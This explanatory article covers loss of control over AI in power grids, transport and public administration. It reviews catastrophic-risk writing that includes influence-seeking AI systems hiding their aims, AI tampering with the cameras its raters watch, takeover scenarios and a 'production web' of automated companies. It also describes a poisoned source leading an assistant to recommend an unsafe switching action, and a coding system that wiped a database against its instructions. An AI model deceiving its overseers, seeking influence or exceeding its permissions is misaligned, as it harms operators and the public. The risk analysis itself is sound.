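# Loss of control over AI systems in energy, transport and government infrastructure

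## How infrastructure is controlled and what AI decides in it

Loss of control over AI in infrastructure means that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system that runs a power grid, a transport network or a public service, or that they no longer get what they need from the infrastructure it runs. The idea is part of a wider debate about catastrophic risk from AI. An AI system works towards a measurable target, which may differ from what people want. If a whole region depends on what the system runs, people may then fail to correct the problem in time, either because the system works against them or because they lack the knowledge or organisation.

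Automatic control of infrastructure is much older than the debate about losing control of AI, and most of it uses no machine learning. How much danger AI adds depends on which decisions people give it and who can still intervene when a decision is bad. The electricity grid is a useful first example because its engineers have documented who or what decides at each step, with times in seconds.

### The control loop of a power grid

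Operational technology is the hardware and software that run physical equipment such as breakers, valves and traffic signals. Much of it works in a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding what to do and acting. On a power grid, the main quantity to sense is frequency. Alternating current in North America cycles 60 times a second (60 hertz), and a region's large generators turn in step with it. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, compares each region to a single large machine. The machine speeds up and the frequency rises above 60 hertz when generators supply more than customers use, and it slows down when they supply less. A frequency reading therefore shows from moment to moment whether supply matches demand.

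Suppose that a large generator fails, which according to NERC happens daily. The grid's frequency starts to fall from its normal 60 hertz. Nobody decides anything in the first few seconds. The spinning mass of the other generators gives up some of its energy, which slows the fall. Governors, which work like cruise control in a car, detect the drop and feed more mechanical power to their generators. A typical governor would bring its generator to full output if frequency fell by 5 per cent, or 3 hertz. Electric motors in factories and homes turn more slowly and draw less power. Together these responses stop the fall within about a minute, but they do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz.

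When a failure upsets the balance between supply and demand on a power grid, software in a control room restores it over the next ten minutes or so. Each area of the grid has a balancing authority, the organisation that must keep supply and demand matched there. Its monitoring system collects readings from generators and power lines, typically every two to six seconds. A program called automatic generation control uses the readings to calculate one number, the area control error, and sends signals that raise or lower the output of particular generators. A dispatcher can add adjustments by hand. Over the following hours, staff replace the reserves they used, so that the grid can survive the next failure.

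Behind this fast loop runs a slower one, which decides which generators are available in the first place. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *AI for Energy*, describes it as a sequence of optimisation problems. Commitment settles which generators to switch on or off, and dispatch settles how much each one produces and how much it holds in reserve. A stripped-down textbook version of dispatch looks like this:

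minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = D, Σ rᵢ ≥ R and pᵢ + rᵢ ≤ Pᵢ

Here cᵢ is the cost of a unit of power from generator i, pᵢ its output, rᵢ the reserve it holds back and Pᵢ its capacity, while D is the expected demand and R the reserve the operator requires. Real versions add the physics of the power lines. Anything the operator cares about has to be included as a cost or a constraint, or it won't affect the solution.

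Some equipment at the end of the control loop acts on its own. For example, under-frequency relays cut off chosen blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second when grid frequency falls to a preset value. The aim is to keep the rest of the grid running during a severe disturbance. Such a relay is an independent safeguard, meaning a protective device or rule that works regardless of what the control-room software does.

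### Targets, and what people want from them

The area control error shows in miniature how a measured target relates to a human purpose. If one leaves out small corrections for meters and clocks, NERC defines it as

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number of megawatts per 0.1 hertz, expresses how much help the area owes to the common frequency. In NERC's worked example an area has agreed to buy 300 megawatts and is in fact drawing 310. Its B is −50, and the frequency stands at 60.01 hertz, slightly high. The first bracket gives −10 megawatts and the frequency term adds 5, so the error is −5. The area should generate 5 megawatts more.

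People want a reliable electricity supply at a price they can afford. Area control error is a proxy objective, a measurable target that a system is set to improve in place of what people actually want. The true objective is what the people affected or responsible actually want, whether or not anybody measures it. Even this well-made proxy can conflict slightly with its purpose. In the example, the frequency is already too high, and adding 5 megawatts would correct the area's own error but push the frequency a little higher. NERC concedes that the instruction looks counterintuitive. Its performance standard therefore accounts for whether an area's error is making the common frequency better or worse, and NERC notes that compliance with the standard would drive the decision on when, or whether, to correct the 5 megawatts. Engineers added this further measure because they had noticed the conflict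 between the proxy and its purpose, so there is no such safeguard where nobody has noticed one.

Correction is any human act that changes, overrides, retrains or switches off a deployed system. It is a normal part of grid operators' work. *Standard BAL-005-0b*, an older NERC rule for balancing authorities across North America, required them to run automatic generation control continuously unless doing so harmed the reliability of the wider grid. If the automatic control stopped working, they had to adjust generation by hand.

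Governors respond to a disturbance within milliseconds to seconds, too fast for an operator to correct them while it is happening. Engineers accept this because a governor applies a fixed rule to one local measurement, so they can work out its response beforehand. Requiring human approval for every action would rule out the existing grid, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone can predict what a new system will do in the seconds when nobody can intervene.

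### Authority levels

A system's authority level is how far it may act. Some systems only advise, and a person decides and acts. For example, a program may tell a control room how much power the city will need tomorrow. Other systems act only after a person approves, such as a program that prepares a switching plan and waits for an engineer's signature. Others act alone. Automatic generation control does this, and so does a robotaxi, which has no one in the front seat to approve each lane change.

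*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses a finer scale of four "oversight modes" for critical infrastructure. When a human is in the loop, the system cannot proceed without approval. When a human is on the loop, the system runs by itself while a supervisor watches and can interrupt it or take back control. When humans are out of the loop, it runs without routine intervention, inside preset safety limits and with a fallback. When a human is in command, people set the goals, the limits and the thresholds at which a decision must pass to them. On the loop and out of the loop both fall under acting alone, and they differ in whether anyone is watching. Human in command is more a condition that can apply at every level of authority than a level of its own.

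The two authors also propose when to use each mode. They would automate millisecond load balancing, because people are too slow for it, and put maintenance prediction and steady operation under a supervisor. Restoring service after a failure would require approval before each step, because an error could do major harm. In a large crisis, people would make the strategic choices. These are recommendations, not a survey of practice, but they show that one installation may need several modes at once and may have to switch between them as conditions change. A single label for "the AI that runs the grid" would therefore nearly always be wrong.

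### Three kinds of system

The term "AI" covers programs with very little in common. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the United States' infrastructure security agency, CISA, and eight partner agencies, focuses on machine learning and language models, but its description of AI techniques includes even ladder logic, the rule-based programming of industrial controllers. By that standard, infrastructure has used AI for many years, so arguments about loss of control need narrower categories.

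Fixed optimisers and forecasting models repeat one calculation. A fixed optimiser solves the dispatch problem above, using a cost and constraints that a person wrote down and an engineer can read. A forecasting model learns from past data how demand, wind or equipment wear usually behaves, and its proxy objective is usually to minimise average error. Neither has a variable for the control room staff or for whether they will switch it off. Such a system can efficiently optimise for a badly chosen proxy, but it is hard to see how it could try to prevent correction.

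Controllers trained by reinforcement learning get their behaviour in a different way. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical score, the reward, often in a simulator before anyone connects the system to real equipment. For the heating of an office block a designer might write the reward at each step as

reward = −(price × energy used) − λ × (degrees outside the comfort range)

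with λ setting how much money a degree of discomfort is worth. The controller tries out settings, sees how the reward changes and gradually comes to prefer settings that score well over the whole day. It may learn to warm the building before a price rise although nobody wrote a rule to that effect. The reward is still open to inspection, but the behaviour is not something an engineer can read off from it. Somebody has to test for it, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

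AI agents are systems, today usually built on a large language model, that plan steps and use tools to complete a task. They are instructed largely in ordinary language. Asked to find out why a substation keeps raising alarms, an agent might search the maintenance records, write a short program and draft a work order. CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. An agent can also take in information about its own situation, such as a message saying that staff plan to replace it. For this reason, arguments that a system might resist correction apply mostly to agents, and perhaps to some very capable trained controllers. Arguments about bad proxies apply to all three kinds of system.

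Commercial labels do little to distinguish the kinds. A supplier may call a product "AI-powered" whether it uses a forecast, a set of rules or a trained controller, and products often combine them.

### What AI decides today

CISA and its partners sort industrial systems into numbered layers, from sensors and motors at level 0 to company offices at levels 4 and 5, and list uses of AI at each. Prediction models belong mostly to levels 0 to 3. Some modern local controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. At level 2, models check equipment for early signs of trouble and alert an operator. At level 3, which supervises a whole site, they predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. Language models and agents are typically used in business processes at levels 4 and 5, and may work on data that the company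 has copied out of the operational network. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common AI is at each level.

The nine agencies would like to keep this arrangement. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can make up plausible but false information. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to remain able to switch to conventional automation or manual operation.

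*AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70 per cent of grid operators said they used AI for asset management and planning, 54 per cent for grid development, and only 23 per cent for daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to give it an advisory role. CSIS describes AI tools in electricity as still at the pilot stage and says even the most mature applications have not reached large scale in the United States. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, describes more activity, with operators in the United States and elsewhere having already begun to use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict swings in supply and demand. Many companies have started using AI, but few use it extensively, and hardly any seem to let a learned system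 make the main balancing decisions.

An AI system with only an advisory role can still have considerable influence. In the dispatch problem, D is a forecast. If a learned model supplies it and nobody questions it, an error in the model passes straight into the schedule for every generator. Errors can also enter through line ratings, the limits on how much power each transmission line may carry. Operators have traditionally used fixed, cautious ratings, which leave capacity idle. CSIS describes AI tools that instead estimate the limit from local weather, raising it when wind cools the line and lowering it in hot, still air. Such a tool does not move equipment, but it supplies the safety limit that the dispatch program uses, and a person with the authority to reject that number may have no independent way to check it.

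Surveys of this sort also miss some use. In *SoK*, a review of security research on AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe "shadow AI", in which staff use public chatbots or other unapproved tools to troubleshoot, write code or support operational decisions, without risk assessment or logging. They argue that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than assurance methods are maturing. A company may truthfully answer that it has no language model in operations while one of its engineers consults one every day. It is hard to say how often this happens because the use is undocumented.

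AI acts alone more readily in buildings, where mistakes do less harm. The company Parity sells automated control of heating and cooling. Tech Brew (2025) reports that its system precools rooms before the grid runs short of power on a hot afternoon, then trims the air conditioning by small, precise amounts during the shortage. Participants saved 20 to 30 per cent on their energy bills, though this figure comes from the trade press, not a controlled trial. The proxy objective is to reduce energy use at the times that matter to the grid, within a limit set by comfort. Parity's managing director, James Hannah, says that what had been missing was knowing how far one can go before comfort suffers. Building staff had often been reluctant to cut cooling by hand on hot days for fear of upsetting residents or guests. That reluctance gave the true objective some rough protection. Automation removed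 it, so the product's worth depends on how well its comfort limit replaces that protection.

A conference paper from ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency council, describes similar products that can control individual rooms. Companies can install many of them on top of an existing building management system, which in principle makes correction easier because the older system remains underneath.

Transport depends heavily on machines that act without human approval, since a moving vehicle cannot wait for it. Sharma and Pursiainen cite autonomous road vehicles and autonomous surface ships, which navigate in real time, and drones that inspect infrastructure. They describe the basic task of such machines as reaching a goal while avoiding collisions. For a single journey, this task is a fairly close proxy for the true objective, because most of what the vehicle must not do can be stated in physical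 terms. The proxy is less close for a network. A traffic signal that keeps cars moving at its own junction may lengthen the queue at the next one or leave pedestrians waiting, and collision counts would not show this harm.

Government decisions follow a slower loop, in which an office receives claims or tax returns, decides on them, and then pays, refuses or investigates. A program may only advise, by ranking claims for a caseworker to examine, or it may stop a payment by itself, which leaves much of the correction to whoever hears the appeal. Sharma and Pursiainen say that public administration makes limited use of autonomous systems such as robots, mainly for security and surveillance under a human supervisor. They are discussing physical machines, so they don't address how often software settles a benefit claim or flags a taxpayer for fraud.

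The table compares these uses with one another and with conventional generation control, which is in the top row. "Probably" marks an inference from how such a system works.

| Use | Target measured | Authority level | Who can override | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic generation control on the grid (conventional automation) | Area control error within set limits | Acts alone | The dispatcher, by manual control | NERC |
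| Generator commitment and dispatch (fixed optimiser) | Cost, with generation equal to load | Probably varies between operators | Probably control-room staff | Van Hentenryck |
| Load forecasting (forecasting model) | Probably forecast error | Advises | Control-room staff, who make the decision | CSIS |
| Small models inside local industrial controllers | Anomalies, load balance or a known safe state | Probably acts alone in some uses | Probably the plant operator | CISA |
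| Parity's heating and cooling control | Energy use when the grid is short, within a comfort limit | Acts alone | Probably building staff | Tech Brew |
| Shifting household appliances to cheaper hours | Cost by time of day | Acts alone | Probably the householder | RAND |
| Autonomous road vehicles and ships | Reaching a goal without collision | Acts alone, with varying supervision | A supervisor, where there is one | Sharma and Pursiainen |
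| Security and surveillance robots in public administration | Probably coverage of a site | Acts alone under supervision | The supervising operator | Sharma and Pursiainen |

None of the entries is an AI agent with direct control of heavy equipment. The learned systems that act alone mostly control one building or one vehicle at a time. But a program that adjusts a million thermostats at once can matter as much to a grid operator as a large generator. Virtual power plants, for example, are software that pools rooftop solar panels, electric cars, thermostats and industrial loads and runs them as if they were a single power station. According to CSIS, the US Department of Energy projects that they could meet 10 to 20 per cent of peak demand by 2030.

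### The case for deployment

Operators have good reasons to use AI more than they do now. The clearest figures come from a RAND study, *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched the scientific literature on the United States, the European Union, China and Britain for AI applications, then tested some of them in PyPSA, a computer model of power systems. They modelled one very cold week in Europe, when heating demand strained the grid, because the best data they could find were European.

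RAND summarises the results for three applications. Load reduction in commercial and industrial buildings, which automatically adjusts heating and cooling to hold temperatures more efficiently, did best. It more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Load shifting, such as delaying a washing machine until the evening, had little effect on prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations in demand. Automatic control of wind farm turbines produced almost no savings.

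Reserves matter more here than the cost saving. A grid draws on them when a generator fails, and a shortage would do the most harm in a cold week. If building control can double reserves, keeping AI out also carries a risk to life, and anyone who argues for doing so has to take that risk into account.

The result comes from a simulation of a single week, chosen because the grid was under strain, so it cannot be used to estimate savings over a year or in a hot climate. Installed products may also perform less well than the modelled ones. Van Soest and colleagues found support for applications on the customer's side of the electricity meter but no evidence that those on the grid's side were effective, though they say the limits of their method may explain the lack of evidence. They also found that combining applications would not necessarily improve every aspect of energy security. RAND has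 since used a separate simulation to explore what happens when only some grid operators have AI.

The modelled benefits thus come from buildings and appliances, where AI already acts alone. An operator could gain much of the benefit without giving a learned system any authority over generators or transmission lines. But companies may go further. RAND expects energy companies to come under tremendous pressure to use AI to reduce costs. Participants also talked about moving faster at a meeting of some 70 executives and engineers, led by a group of organisations that included Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative. Liang Min, the initiative's managing director, says the energy system will need better data and faster planning to move at the speed AI now requires.

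### Accidents and attacks

Much of what people write about AI and infrastructure concerns sabotage. Urgent Communications' *Artificial intelligence can help manage the grid but creates risks* reports that the US Department of Energy divides the risks to the grid into attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, compromised supply chains and unintentional failures of AI models. Loss of control belongs with the unintentional failures. It covers systems that do what their operators deployed them to do, but with bad results, and systems that go beyond it, such as an agent that has permission to diagnose a fault and also changes the settings. The other three categories involve a human adversary and call for different defences.

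A deliberate attack and an outdated document can cause much the same failure. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company that gives its engineers an AI assistant for sorting incidents and planning maintenance. An adversary tampers with one of the sources the assistant consults. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks consistent with procedure but is unsafe, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. The assistant could make the same recommendation without an attack, while doing the job the company gave it, if it relied on a manual that nobody had updated since the substation was last rebuilt.

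## How the literature on catastrophic risk describes the danger

Writers on catastrophic risk worry about failures that nobody manages to correct. A blackout caused by an AI assistant relying on an outdated manual would not be one of these, because engineers would find the manual and replace it. The writers disagree about how an uncorrected failure would happen. Some describe a sudden collapse that leaves AI systems in control, while others describe a slow loss of human influence during which services such as railways may even improve. Few of them discuss power grids or railways at length, and their arguments do not all apply equally well to such systems.

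### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave one of the earliest technical warnings in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that machines do some tasks so much faster than people that people may understand how a machine did its task only long after it has finished, when their criticism comes too late to prevent harm. He also rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, citing checkers programs of the time that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them.

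To correct a machine, people need a way to act on it and enough information to know when they should. Wiener pointed out that they may have the means but lack the information. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output. The factory is not especially fast and the owner can switch it off, but he may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener feared the same mistake in war. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while sacrificing national survival, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

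Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people cannot intervene. Before using one, he wrote, people should be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not merely something that resembles it. Governors on generators act just as fast, but engineers can predict their response, so the warning applies most strongly to machines that are both fast and hard to understand.

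Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to grow in step with the machines' performance. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write a similar idea as a formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capacity of AI systems to act with serious consequences at time t, C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt them, and G is the gap between the two. The two authors admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure. A growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula is useful for comparing AI capacity with control, but no one can calculate a risk from it.

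### Getting what one can measure

Wiener's examples mostly involve one machine and one owner. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend (AI alignment), extends the problem to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought catastrophe would probably not take the form of one malicious machine seizing power by surprise, and he described a different scenario in two parts.

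The first part of Christiano's account begins with the fact that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can use it to learn which messages win votes, but not whether voting that way would help create the society the voters want. Christiano's other examples include the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Easily measured goals already have an advantage in human institutions, and machine learning widens it because a program can search through far more strategies than people can.

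In Christiano's scenario, companies and government offices use AI to pursue proxies such as profit or the number of complaints. This goes well at first, because people notice when a proxy misfires and improve it. Later the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it, so they automate the repairs, which are also optimised for some measurable target. Eventually, the combined effect of millions of systems, each optimising something simple, obstructs large attempts at reform. Christiano expects no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while. A state that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. In the end people have no real ability to influence where their society is going, an outcome he calls "going out with a whimper".

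Government fits this account best of the sectors considered here. Christiano imagines a police system that lowers complaints by suppressing them and hides information about its failures. Electricity supply is harder to fake because customers notice outages, but it could still drift away from what people want in less visible ways, such as who pays for it or how much reserve it holds for a bad winter.

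The second part of the story concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because scoring well would gain it more influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. Early on, they would make themselves useful and look harmless. Alarming failures would occasionally happen, but if people dealt quickly with every small one, they might never see a medium-sized failure that would lead to a stronger response.

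The part of Christiano's account most relevant to infrastructure describes a society that could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack triggers the failure. A few systems respond badly and make the disturbance larger. Other systems then face conditions unlike those of their training and fail as well, and frightened people make matters worse. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand this without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines.

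He accepts that the immediate damage might look like any other breakdown of a complex system. Afterwards, however, people would still face capable, influence-seeking systems that they could probably not get rid of. In his account, the catastrophe is therefore more than a cascade of blackouts. On a grid without such systems, engineers would eventually restart the power stations.

### Force and dependence

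In a comment on the online version of *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its wording misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies are involved. The news site Vox had described the first part of the story as a future of human irrelevance rather than extinction. Shulman argued that the AI systems in the story end up controlling or creating military force that humanity cannot overcome, and that readers need to know this to understand how the story ends.

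Christiano partly agreed. He said he had miscommunicated the end state and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he expected failure to come before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail. He did not think killer robots were a short-term concern in the world of the first part, because people could train systems to choose actions that lead to videos human raters find acceptable. Shulman replied that a system could satisfy the raters by tampering with the camera, as Christiano had written elsewhere. Christiano answered that most ways of doing so would leave hints that a weaker AI could recognise, at least until quite late.

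Shulman also doubted that a slow decline could last. He argued that people would use AI to undo the damage if they still had fairly trustworthy systems, and that things would quickly get much worse if they had lost the power to undo it. Christiano agreed that a takeover would follow soon, perhaps within about a year.

The objection matters for infrastructure because a dispatch program has no physical force to use against people. A technician can open a breaker by hand, and independent safeguards such as relays would still work. For the loss to be permanent, something must keep people from taking the system out of service. One possibility is force, which would require AI systems with powers well beyond running a grid. The other is dependence, where people could switch the system off but don't because they would suffer too much without it. Christiano mentioned both in a 2021 interview on the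 podcast AXRP. He said that once people have delegated their work to a vast number of AI systems, they have no other options, and that the systems could also stop them from reversing the change.

Dependence asks less of the technology. It needs no system that plans against its operators, only one that has become hard to replace.

### Harm with nobody in charge

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified and whether they acted deliberately. They identify six types. In the first, nobody in particular is responsible. In the second and third, a technology has a bigger or a worse effect than its makers expected. In the fourth, the makers do not care about the harm. The last two involve weaponisation.

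A program can have a bigger effect than expected because there are many copies of it. A chatbot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone, the park becomes unbearably crowded. Critch and Russell conclude that a system should behave differently, usually more cautiously, depending on how many copies are running. The same reasoning applies to software that shifts household electricity use to cheap hours. This makes no difference to the grid when one home does it, but could create a new peak in demand if a million homes switch on together at midnight.

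Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real case of harm without a responsible party. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage. The crash supports the claim that separate automated systems can together do great harm that no one intended, but not that such harm is permanent. Critch and Russell say only that recovery might not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

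A fictional story about a "production web" illustrates how regaining control could become impossible. Companies adopt AI tools to help managers, and the tools gradually take over management. Fully automated companies offer lower prices and negotiate faster, so companies that keep human workers fail or automate too. Automated companies prefer to trade with each other, and eventually a group of them, including utilities, freight, construction and manufacturing, can supply everything its members need. For a time most people live better. But the companies' software has learned from imitating business leaders to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, and the companies no longer need human workers or customers. Auditors find no records that a person could follow. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are everywhere, well protected and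 necessary for basic needs.

In the best ending, people agree to shut the production web down and endure decades of economic dislocation, perhaps with famine. In the worst, they fight it and lose, or die before they can organise. The story is an illustration, not evidence that any of this will happen. It is most useful for showing the harm a shutdown would do. Stopping a company that provides water and electricity cuts off those supplies, and millions of people have to agree on when that is justified. Critch and Russell compare the difficulty to that of regulating the fossil fuel industry. The comparison is imperfect, because oil companies have owners and staff who defend them for their own benefit, whereas few people would defend the production web.

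*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) divides the causes into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. In an AI race, competition drives people to deploy AI unsafely, although this benefits nobody. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them. Both can affect a utility that has bought an ordinary product from an honest supplier. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against letting AI oversee critical infrastructure unless someone has proved it safe. Such advice does not depend on expecting extinction, since the nine agencies behind the CISA guidance start from ordinary industrial safety and also oppose using language models for safety decisions.

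### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control gradually, without a sudden event or AI systems that coordinate to seize power. They begin by asking why large institutions now serve people reasonably well. One reason is explicit control, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. A government that needs workers to pay taxes has to keep them alive and fairly content, whatever its leaders would prefer. Kulveit and colleagues consider this implicit protection easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

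They illustrate the point with the American economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. People earn money by working and influence what is produced by spending it. If AI can do nearly all the work more cheaply, people have less influence as both workers and consumers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Investors prefer machines because, unlike people, they can be copied. Regulation adds to AI's advantage, since employers must follow many rules on human labour and few on AI.

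Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, before AI is good enough to replace them. A grid operator that expected to automate its control room in ten years might train fewer dispatchers now. If the automation then fell short, the operator would lack people able to take over.

The economy, culture and the state can normally restrain one another, but in this account those restraints weaken together. Companies that profit from automation spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for the economy. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps very comfortable, but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle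 to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI systems may outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and the economy may stop maintaining infrastructure and supply chains that people need. At that stage, a power grid might work well but send most of its output to data centres.

This version of the danger does not require any individual AI system to be faulty. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each system follow its designer's intentions would not prevent it, because the designers are under pressure to remove people from the work. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

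Scenarios in which people gradually lose control depend on AI becoming better than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technical progress over the long period in which people lose power. Infrastructure gives a reason to question that assumption, because AI needs electricity, cooling and spare parts. A society that neglected its grid badly enough to endanger people might also slow AI down. That would not help much if the neglect affected only the parts of the grid that serve homes.

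*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. For example, a power grid might lose experienced staff and spare equipment until an ordinary ice storm is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### What counts as losing control

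These works differ in what they mean by loss of control, and some hardly use the term. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition and found none. Definitions from other industries did not help, since in aviation the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in the car industry it can mean a sideways swing that takes the vehicle off course.

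Even the two definitions that came out of broad consultation differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large international group of experts, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real incident in which a coding system wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. The incident counts as loss of control under the European definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the report's definition, because people easily regained control.

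In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which people's oversight of an autonomous, general-purpose AI is too weak to keep it in check, with unintended results that could be catastrophic. They also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, which is one practical consequence of vague definitions.

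Stix and colleagues propose degrees instead of a single line. A deviation causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction. To place the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Two of the 12 involved disruption of critical national infrastructure and four involved extinction. They scored each on a scale from 0 to 100:

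score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale goes up to 550 trillion dollars. Stix and colleagues put the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about 1.4 billion dollars, which gives a score of 62. They took this figure from an American government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation. The lowest cost among the 12 scenarios is 30 billion dollars, so none of them is a deviation. The literature's concrete scenarios thus start well above the harm that most infrastructure accidents cause.

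Stix and colleagues graph severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but they use the same cost estimate for both. An expensive blackout that ends by itself therefore appears at the same point on the graph as an equally expensive failure that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure. For infrastructure, persistence probably needs a separate estimate, such as the number of weeks an operator would need to replace the system.

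Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, begin by asking what it means to have control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. Influence over things is not enough, they argue, if people cannot get what they want from them. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook.

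Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals, and they need a working control loop. They also need "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. On a power grid, that would include spare generation. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. People can lose control if any of these requirements isn't met, even if no AI system has gained it.

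The last column of the table applies each definition to an invented case, which shows how much the choice of definition matters. A regional grid operator has handed dispatch to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Staff can switch it off at any moment, but they can no longer run dispatch without it, so switching it off would black out the region. The controller keeps costs down partly by leaving one valley short of power on winter evenings.

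| Definition | What counts as loss of control | Can people regain control? | Does the invented case count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | General-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control | There is no clear path | No, the controller is not general-purpose |
| EU Code of Practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Possibly | Probably not, as the code covers general-purpose models and staff can shut this one down |
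| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI | Left open | No, the controller is not general-purpose |
| Stix and colleagues: deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, fairly easily | Possibly, if the harm is small and the operator soon finds a replacement |
| Stix and colleagues: bounded | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Possibly, if the damage is great |
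| Stix and colleagues: strict | Maximal, permanent harm such as extinction | No | No |
| Chin and colleagues | People cannot set attainable goals and reliably achieve them | Possibly | Yes, the valley does not reliably get electricity |

In their summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Chin and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control, which is similar to the 2025 wording. Such definitions suit agents built on language models, but they leave out most of the learned systems that act alone in infrastructure today, which are narrow controllers.

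Under the definition of Chin and colleagues, a loss of control can be shown without proving that an AI system could outwit its operators, or even that it has goals. An off switch does not guarantee control, because the operator in the example has one but cannot accept the consequences of using it. The definition also makes trained staff, spare capacity and the ability to change suppliers part of control, so these have to be protected too. Chin and colleagues also note that control depends on whose perspective is taken and at what level. The operator in the example may be meeting its own targets while the valley has lost control over its power supply.

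The definition's drawback is its breadth. An ice storm that brings down power lines also keeps people from achieving their goals. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, has long been possible and does not require anything close to superintelligence. Anyone who blames AI for such a loss therefore has to show what the AI contributed, and even a proven case is weak evidence about whether people could lose control permanently.

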